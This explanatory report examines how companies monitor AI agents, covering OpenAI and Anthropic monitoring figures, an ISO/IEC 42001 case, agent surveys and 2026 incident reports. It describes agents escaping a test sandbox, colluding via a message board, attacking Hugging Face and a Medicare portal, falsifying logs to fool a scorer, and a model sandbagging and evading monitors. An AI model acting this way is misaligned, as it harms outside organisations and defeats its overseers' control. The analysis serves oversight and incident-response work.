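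METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, later estimated that OpenAI's system could monitor only about 75 to 94 per cent of the internal traffic of agents running on GPT-5.5 or models at least as strong, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. This estimate does not directly contradict the earlier figure, because the two cover different models and kinds of traffic. A customer or regulator therefore needs to know what a coverage percentage is a percentage of. The retailer, for example, could truthfully claim to monitor every refund agent its engineers built even if 150 agents from the vendor were not monitored.

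### A monitor from the same family

Critics objected that OpenAI was using its latest model, which it did not fully trust, to monitor copies of itself. If the model began to scheme, it might not report itself. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the system agreed that collusion was a concern and said the company needed to measure it. The researcher argued that the most powerful models were still the best monitors for now, partly because the main problem was an excessive focus on completing the task or appearing to complete it. OpenAI also has several models, including older ones, monitor each run.

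An additional monitor helps only to the extent that it catches deviations the others miss. Two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of deviations would together miss 1 per cent if their mistakes were independent, but 10 per cent if they missed the same ones.

An agent and its monitor can share a blind spot without colluding. If the retailer's refund rule says "within 30 days" without a starting date, an agent and a monitor built on the same model may both count from delivery, and the monitor will approve every late refund. A monitor built on another provider's model might read the rule differently, but the surest remedy is to state in the rule when the 30 days start.

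When asked how the monitor would cope with attacks designed to evade it, the same researcher said that an agent would first have to devise such an attack. The researcher added that monitors should be able to detect this planning, because models at the time seemed to have little control over their chains of thought.

This reply became less convincing when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks that the internal monitors missed. OpenAI saw no evidence that the model hid reasoning within ordinary text.

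These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to hide, so they show what it can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI also reports that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

The two findings are hard to separate, because a monitor that misses more deviations also raises fewer flags. Suppose Sol deviated 1,000 times and the monitor caught 90 per cent, giving 900 flags. If Astra received 450 flags, it might have deviated 500 times with the same detection rate, or 1,000 times with a detection rate of 45 per cent. Astra stayed within its authorised scope more reliably in OpenAI's separate alignment tests, which makes a real improvement more likely, but we can't tell from the number of flags how large it was.

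OpenAI itself concludes that it needs methods that look beyond the chain of thought. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes an expanded system with several layers:

1. Activation probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity.
2. Reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use.
3. Investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to intervene.
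4. Human responders investigate the alerts and act on them.

The probes do not depend on what the model writes, so they may help where its chain of thought leaves something out. OpenAI now applies the system to evaluations and to all reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model learns from rewards) of its frontier models, as well as to internal coding. The retailer could copy the other three layers, but it could not normally use probes on a rented model, because the provider does not share the model's internal activity.

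OpenAI also monitors for misalignment whenever outside customers use Astra with tools. If the retailer's refund agents ran on Astra, the retailer would have a second monitor that it did not have to build. However, OpenAI has no reason to know the retailer's 30-day rule, so its monitoring would probably not flag a refund on day 34.

### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

Anthropic runs far more agents than the retailer. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on its most-used internal platform at any one time, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. One monitor checks each action, usually within seconds, before the agent carries it out, and another analyses the agents' activity afterwards.

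| | OpenAI, to March 2026 | Anthropic, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When the monitor acts | Within 30 minutes after a run | Before each action, and again afterwards |
| Volume | Tens of millions of runs in five months | Over 1 billion decisions in a month |
| What it flagged or blocked | About 1,000 moderate alerts | 1 in 47,000 decisions blocked; about 100,000 transcripts a week flagged |
| What people review | Suspicious cases | About 50 high-priority cases a week |

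Checking an action beforehand can prevent harm that a review 30 minutes later could only limit. But a check that takes seconds relies mostly on what has happened so far, so it can miss actions that look harmless until others follow. Anthropic says its two monitors together should catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. Such gradual behaviour includes faults like the loop between the refund agents and the agent that labels customers, though the figures do not show how often Anthropic's system has found one.

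The two companies' rates are not comparable, because OpenAI's is per run and the other is per decision, and a run can contain many decisions. If a run had 100 decisions, one block in 47,000 decisions could mean one in every 470 runs, far more often than OpenAI's one moderate alert in perhaps 30,000 runs. A block may also be for something minor, such as an agent trying to open a file it does not need.

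Anthropic's monitor blocked one in 47,000 decisions, which comes to at least 21,000 in August, or nearly 700 a day. The second system flags 100,000 transcripts each week for further automated review, and about one in 2,000 of those reaches a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that this system flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000, which implies that it processes 50 to 100 million a week.

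The automated review in the middle therefore makes most of the judgements. If it wrongly dismissed one flagged transcript in 1,000, people would miss about 100 cases a week that deserved their attention, twice as many as they now see. A company with such a system should regularly give its human reviewers a random sample of the dismissed cases.

One month of figures is not enough to tell whether the agents are drifting, but Anthropic plans to publish these measurements regularly. If blocks were independent, chance would rarely move the monthly total of 21,000 by more than 1.5 per cent. A rise in the rate from one in 47,000 to one in 44,000 would increase the total by about 7 per cent, so it would stand out. But blocks are often not independent, since one confused agent can try the same forbidden action dozens of times, so the count can vary more by chance.

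A real rise could still mean that the agents behaved worse, that they had started on riskier work, or that Anthropic had made the monitor stricter. Anthropic could separate these causes by running August's monitor on a sample of later actions and comparing similar kinds of work. The retailer faces the same problem whenever it updates its monitor, so it should keep a copy of the old version.

Both companies wrote their own accounts of how well they monitor their agents. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its employees. These evaluators would be able to test the miss rate independently. The experiment with auditors in Gujarat suggests that it will matter who chooses and pays them.

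These records also don't show how often an agent does permitted work badly, which is the most ordinary kind of error for a company such as the retailer. The monitors look for agents that exceed their permissions or act against a user's wishes, so a fleet could go a year without a serious alert and still decide 4 per cent of refund requests wrongly.

### ISO/IEC 42001 at a logistics company

Unlike the two accounts above, *TVS Sidekick* (Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that is building a management system under ISO/IEC 42001. TVS Supply Chain Solutions, which runs warehousing and transport for other firms, developed an assistant called Sidekick at its UK business. Employees ask it questions in Microsoft Teams, and it writes answers using relevant passages it finds in company documents and program code.

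The company already had management systems for information security, quality, health and safety, business continuity and environmental management. It began by comparing the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 with these, and identified three areas that needed most work:

- AI risks (clauses 6.1 and 8)
- Monitoring, measurement and internal audit (clauses 9.1 and 9.2)
- Management review and improvement (clauses 9.3 and 10)

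The focus areas did not include scope, leadership, roles, objectives, training or documents, which is what ISO's common structure should make possible. The three remaining areas are also the ones that matter most for drift.

TVS kept its existing method of judging the likelihood and impact of risks, and started a library of research on AI to keep its list of risks up to date. Employees can query the library through Sidekick itself. TVS also planned regular interviews with users to guide improvements.

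Its monitoring system measured use:

| What TVS measured | Result, March to June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Number of prompts | Over 500 in the first two months, over 250 in the next two |
| Questions per conversation | Rarely more than five on average |
| Response time | Peaks of 46 seconds on average |
| Prompts per person | 46 to 253 for the keenest users, under 20 on average for occasional ones |

None of these figures shows whether an answer was right. If Sidekick began to quote an outdated safety procedure, the response time would stay the same, and the number of questions per conversation might rise because employees had to ask again. The paper classes that number as "user engagement", so the rise could be mistaken for an improvement. Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe the usage figures as a starting point and suggest adding automatic evaluation of the answers and channels for reporting quality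 or safety incidents.

In the interviews, 16 of 24 members of the IT department praised how Sidekick found information, but 13 said it lacked technical detail, a particular problem for developers working with an old programming language. The system's own logs did not show this. The retailer could similarly ask shop staff which refunds surprised them.

The case shows that an existing management system makes ISO/IEC 42001 easier to adopt. The paper has no before-and-after measurements of quality, so it's unclear whether the standard improved Sidekick. Reyero Lobo and colleagues do not report a certificate. They also call ISO/IEC 42001 a harmonised standard, but following it creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

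Running one assistant is also very different from running a fleet. Sidekick received about 750 prompts in four months, or six a day, while the retailer's agents make 20,000 decisions a day. At two minutes each, one person could have checked all of Sidekick's answers in about 25 hours, so TVS did not need to work out which ones to sample. Sidekick chooses between sources of information, but the paper describes it answering questions, not sending money or changing records, so a wrong answer does harm only if an employee acts on it. With a single assistant, nobody has to find out who owns it, and it cannot pass its mistakes on to 399 others.

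### Forecasts and surveys

Gartner forecasts that an average Fortune 500 company will have over 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. That is at least a 10,000-fold increase in three years, so the number would have to double about every 11 or 12 weeks. The average could also hide large differences between companies. If 50 of the 500 companies had 1.5 million agents each and the rest had none, the average would still be 150,000.

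The forecast also depends on what counts as an agent. At a company with 50,000 employees, 150,000 agents would be three per employee, which is plausible if Gartner includes personal assistants that sort email. Most of those assistants would need much less supervision than an agent that pays refunds.

Anthropic's figure cannot confirm the forecast, because it counts agents running at one moment. If each of its 30,000 agents ran for an hour and was then replaced, the company would start 720,000 agents a day. An organisation that registers every agent separately would need to decide whether to count each of those 720,000 as an agent or only the few dozen types they belong to.

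Surveys of governance tend to report that companies have lost track of their agents. SAP, a business software company, cites a survey by its subsidiary LeanIX in which 98 per cent of companies had deployed agents or planned to, and fewer than half could see an inventory of them. It also cites a Gartner figure that only 13 per cent of organisations believe they have the right governance for agents. SAP has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells AI Agent Hub, which finds, lists and controls agents.

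SAP's article does not include the number of companies surveyed or how LeanIX chose them. The inventory figure is also hard to interpret because the 98 per cent combines companies that run agents with those that only plan to. For example, out of 100 companies, 60 might run agents, 38 might plan to and 45 might have an inventory. If all 45 already run agents, three-quarters of the companies running agents have an inventory. A headline that fewer than half of the companies surveyed have one would be accurate but would give a much worse impression.

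The 13 per cent measures confidence, which can be higher or lower than the quality of governance justifies. A manager who has just discovered 40 forgotten agents may have little confidence even though the company's registry is now fairly complete. Another may feel confident because nobody has checked for unregistered agents.

For *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, Anthropic and a research partner, Material, surveyed over 500 technical leaders in late 2025, from start-ups to large enterprises in several industries. In 57 per cent of the organisations, agents did work that went beyond chat and single-step tasks. A random sample of 500 would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. However, technical leaders probably know more about agents than other managers do, and those who use agents may be more willing to answer a survey about them. Anthropic also has an interest in showing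 that adoption is widespread, because it sells the models on which agents run. The figure does not show how well these organisations control their agents.

| Publisher | Claim | Who answered | What the publisher sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP | Fewer than half have sight of an inventory | Companies; number not given | Software for governing agents |
| Gartner, as SAP cites it | 13% believe their governance is right | Organisations; number not given | Research and advice |
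| Anthropic | 57% use agents beyond single-step tasks | Over 500 technical leaders | AI models and agents |

A survey can be accurate even if its publisher has an interest in the results, and such surveys may even understate the problem. SAP quotes Max Goss, an analyst at Gartner, who warns that employees will probably go around their organisation's controls if they cannot work with the approved tools. Managers who don't know about the unapproved agents these employees use will sincerely report that their inventory is complete.

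Counting ISO/IEC 42001 certificates would not settle the matter either, because a certified organisation may still have no list of its agents.

An organisation can estimate how many agents it has missed by comparing two lists that it compiled separately. Ecologists use this method to count fish in a lake. Suppose the retailer's registry contains R agents, a week of login records reveals L agents, and B agents appear in both. The estimated total is:

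$$\hat{N} = \frac{R \times L}{B}$$

With 380 agents in the registry, 350 in the login records and 330 in both, the estimated total is about 403. The two lists together contain 400 different agents, so about three are probably missing from both. Another 20 are in the login records but were never registered. The estimate assumes that appearing in one list makes an agent no more or less likely to appear in the other. An agent that an employee runs under a personal login may appear in neither, so the true number could be higher.

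## What incident reports show about detection and correction

Unlike alert counts and surveys, incident reports can show how long a fault went unnoticed and whether the repair held. Developers of AI models have published most of the available reports. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents at major developers in which an agent went against what its user wanted, escaped from a test or fabricated its results. This count cannot be converted to a rate without the total number of runs, and it is a poor guide to companies that only use agents, such as the retailer.

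Three disclosures from 2026 concern agents that developers were testing or training. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into an Australian government health portal. Anthropic disclosed problems with misconfigured evaluations.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in an isolated environment, without direct internet access. It tested the models without some of the safeguards used in its commercial products so that the results would reflect the models' full ability.

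The agents found one another through an internal service that supplied them with software, which they turned into a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own programs on Hugging Face's servers, collected login credentials and copied private data and code.

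The technical report that OpenAI published in August describes several earlier chances to stop them:

| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders of incident response are still unaware of the board in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, which responders trace to ExploitGym and the board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
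| 5 July | After the software service fails, responders find that agents have taken control of it | OpenAI takes it offline and rebuilds it; tests resume on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new board | OpenAI detects nothing suspicious until 19 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff begin to stop the test within six hours |
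| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved | It informs Hugging Face and begins containment |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it with its own agents, and the alert that prompted its investigation was about a separate attack on OpenAI's systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for credentials to be revoked and heard that they already had been. Hugging Face might have made the connection anyway, because its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's software service.

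The delay was about 55 days, counted from the internal team's observation in May. On 27 June the security tool did raise an alert, which responders traced to the right test two weeks before the attack began, but the test was allowed to continue. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also points to gaps in monitoring and governance, but the decision to let the test continue best fits the "incident response failure" in its title.

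OpenAI's monitoring of its agents' reasoning had focused on coding rather than on research runs such as ExploitGym. OpenAI could therefore be right that less than 0.1 per cent of its coding traffic went unmonitored, but that figure did not cover the research runs where this incident began. In a management system, this is a fault of scope that a better detector would not have corrected.

The agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions, mainly to deceive the test's automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors finally see. Both findings could be true if the monitors read a separate record. At the retailer, reviewers should compare an agent's account of a refund with the payment system's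 log, which the agent must not be able to edit.

### Why the agents left their task

Part of the cause lay in the test itself. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The chance that an unsolved task came up there, divided by the chance for any other task, was:

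$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

Still, an agent with an impossible task could have reported that it had failed. Attacking another company deviated from intended behaviour, and OpenAI's review of its training records suggests that earlier drift helped lead to it. During one training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the attack, agents increasingly probed systems they had no permission to use. Training rewarded this probing when it helped an agent complete its task, which made similar behaviour more likely.

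OpenAI also measured unauthorised communication between agents during training. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, while the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Suppose agents sent 100 unauthorised messages a day throughout, of which 2 contained data at the beginning and 20 at the end. A control chart of the total would not have shown the tenfold rise in serious cases.

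Whether the behaviour in July counts as drift depends on the baseline. It was drift compared with an earlier version of the model in training, but it would have looked normal in a before-and-after comparison that began with the July test. Change control should have caught it by comparing each new version with the last before a harder test. To the retailer, the same kind of drift would appear as a sudden change on the day its provider released a new model.

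OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to collaborate with other agents, both of which are useful in ordinary work. The longer agents reasoned about a task, the more likely they were to use the message board. An organisation that rewards persistence therefore has to specify when an agent should give up.

The two reports differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could make cheating look legitimate. The remedy depends on which account is right, because hiding the solutions better would not deter an agent that wants to deceive the scorer. Removing impossible tasks should help in either case.

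Contact between agents made the attack worse. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they believed it would help the group's research into cheating, and they generally tended to help other agents. Testing one agent at a time would probably have underestimated the risk.

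### Containment and corrective action

ISO/IEC 42001 distinguishes repairing a fault from removing its cause. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI staff repaired the fault by rebuilding the software service, removing shared credentials from new runs and blocking the flaw that agents had exploited. They did not deal with the impossible tasks or with the agents' readiness to break out. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet through a different flaw. OpenAI should have reviewed whether the repair had worked before it resumed testing.

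After 20 July, OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym completely, removed the software service from the research environment and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On 19 July, after the first attack had ended, agents built on a different model had regained control of the service with keys and code that earlier agents had left behind.

The shutdown also depended on knowing what was running. By 23 July, staff reported that they had ended all work involving the research model's family. Six days later they found one more version, with little traffic, and shut it down. A complete registry of models and agents would have let them stop it with the rest.

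Stopping a model contains the harm, but corrective action also requires the organisation to remove the cause before restarting. OpenAI plans to set severity thresholds for bad behaviour during training, which would determine whether staff contain the model at once, correct it during the run or correct it before the next run. If OpenAI applies these thresholds, it could catch drift before a model reaches a test like ExploitGym.

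The company also now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. On 27 June, staff had instead needed a reason to stop the test. The retailer could adopt the same rule for rare, serious events, such as a payment far above €200, but not for the 218 alerts a day in the earlier example, because most of those were false.

OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its reviews with hindsight from this incident, and a different one may be harder to recognise. An extra day of warning also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the alert of 27 June had given OpenAI 14 days. Researchers interviewed for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone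 will prevent similar incidents.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Two members of METR's staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received over a thousand transcripts. They took no payment, which avoids one of the problems with the auditors in Gujarat. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators say that unexplained redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their work did not cover the warnings in May, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. For most questions about detection and correction, the only evidence is therefore OpenAI's own account.

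METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to training data and permission to run the models involved. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that in October an Australian parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. These experts could follow up an alert like the one on 27 June while the test was still running.

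### The Medicare statistics portal

The committee was responding to an incident that happened before the attack on Hugging Face but became public after it. As part of an internal evaluation, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency, did not give the agent the non-public data it was looking for. The agent then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. It retrieved public and non-public files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

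The agent entered the portal on 18 June, US time. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the delay before OpenAI notified the government at 84 days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in parliament in November, makes it possible to follow the notice further:

| Stage | Days | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
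| From the intrusion to OpenAI's discovery (18 June to 11 August) | 54 | Monitoring of research agents |
| From discovery to OpenAI's email (11 August to 10 September) | 30 | A deadline for telling those affected |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office (10 to 19 September) | 9 | A direct contact and faster escalation |
| Total | 93 | |

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and first saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. Its security team confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office heard about it four days later. Australia's government had good reason to call OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but its own agencies caused some of the delay in the last nine days.

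The intrusion was a deviation because OpenAI wanted research and the agent broke into a server. Calling it drift would require knowing how earlier versions of the agent reacted when a website refused them data, and OpenAI has not published such a baseline. The portal also had a security flaw, but OpenAI could not repair it because the portal belonged to an organisation that had not agreed to take part in the evaluation. OpenAI could only have limited what its agent did on the live internet. The risk assessment before the run should have covered those limits, and real-time monitoring should have caught what the assessment missed.

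OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs. Corrective action includes searching for similar faults elsewhere, a step organisations can easily skip. Here it uncovered an incident that had gone unnoticed for eight weeks. OpenAI had known about the intrusion for 15 days when it published its technical report on the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, but the report does not mention it. The omission is defensible because the report covered a different incident, but readers could not have learned from the report how widespread the behaviour was.

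By late September OpenAI had apologised and announced an Australian task force to guard against future attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary committee that the company now monitored models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounded if one used the internet unexpectedly, so that staff could stop the training. The government permanently switched off the portal and began moving its public data to another site.

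### Recurrence and the duty to report

Kwon said the new monitoring had enabled OpenAI to tell the government of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). That is a large improvement on 84 days if both periods run from the intrusion. If the 48 hours began when OpenAI discovered the access, they should be compared with the 30 days OpenAI took to report the Medicare case after discovering it.

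By September, at least four cases of access to Australian government sites were known, including Medicare. These disclosures do not show that the corrections failed, because an intrusion disclosed in September could have happened in June, before the repair. To count recurrences, investigators need the date of each event as well as the date of its disclosure. Judged by event date, the clearest recurrence in OpenAI's record occurred on 8 July, the day after the company resumed testing.

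Faster disclosure may soon become a legal duty in Australia. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that AI companies would have to report immediately when their models went out of control. However, Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the recommendation only asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and that the government did not release the review's findings. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the proposals set no reporting rule or start date. Ministers hope to pass AI safety laws in 2027.

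A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the Medicare delay. If the law had given OpenAI 72 hours from discovery, the company would have had to notify the government by 14 August, 57 days after the intrusion instead of 84. The first 54 days would have remained, because OpenAI had not yet discovered the intrusion. A strict deadline could also discourage a company from searching its old records, so a reporting law should require monitoring as well.

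### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed problems with misconfigured evaluations going back to April. A misconfiguration is a fault in the agent's environment and can be present from the first run. An agent might follow its instructions exactly while the environment connects it to real systems instead of simulated ones. Comparing the agent's behaviour with its earlier behaviour would not reveal this fault, just as it would not reveal the retailer's date error.

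Change control is the step best suited to this kind of fault. Before each evaluation, someone other than the person who set it up could test whether the environment is as isolated as the plan requires. The retailer would need the same check if it tested refund agents with a simulated payment program, since one wrong address could connect them to real customers' money.

At least three months passed between the earliest of these evaluations and Anthropic's disclosure. That period includes any time the company spent investigating, so it can't be compared directly with the nine days OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face attack.

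Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the parliamentary committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records after that attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites. How reliable this finding is depends on what the logs recorded and how many intrusions the review method would miss. Anthropic could estimate the miss rate by planting records of known intrusions among the real records, as the retailer might plant wrong refunds to test its monitor.

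### Incidents at certified companies

OpenAI's technical report does not mention ISO/IEC 42001, so it cannot show how a certified management system performed. If a developer does hold a certificate, an incident can bear on the standard in three different ways:

- The incident falls outside the certified scope. The certificate then has no bearing on it.
- It falls within the scope, but the company did not follow its own system. This is evidence of decoupling, and perhaps of a weak audit.
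- It falls within the scope and the company met every requirement. Only this would be evidence that the requirements are too weak.

An AI developer's certificate may not cover the systems involved in an incident. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or how its products worked. A certificate that covered only commercial products would have excluded the whole incident. Anyone assessing a developer's certificate should therefore check whether it covers internal models, training and evaluations.

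If the scope includes the research environment, an auditor could ask whether anyone recorded the 26 May observation as a nonconformity, what criteria the on-call staff used on 27 June, and who checked the repair before tests resumed on 7 July. Missing records would point to a failure to follow the standard. If complete records showed that qualified people had assessed the risk, applied the company's criteria and still let the test continue, the case against the standard itself would be stronger, because the standard lets the company set those criteria.

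Even an incident like that would not show that certification has no effect. Suppose 10 of 200 certified companies have a serious incident in a year, compared with 20 of 200 similar uncertified companies. Certification might then have halved the risk, even though a third of the incidents happened at certified companies.

Published reports could make certified companies look worse even when they have fewer incidents. If certified companies have 10 incidents and better monitoring lets them discover 80 per cent, while the others have 20 and discover 30 per cent, the public will hear of eight incidents at certified companies and six at the rest, assuming all of them report what they find. A fair comparison would need independent checks for undiscovered incidents in both groups.
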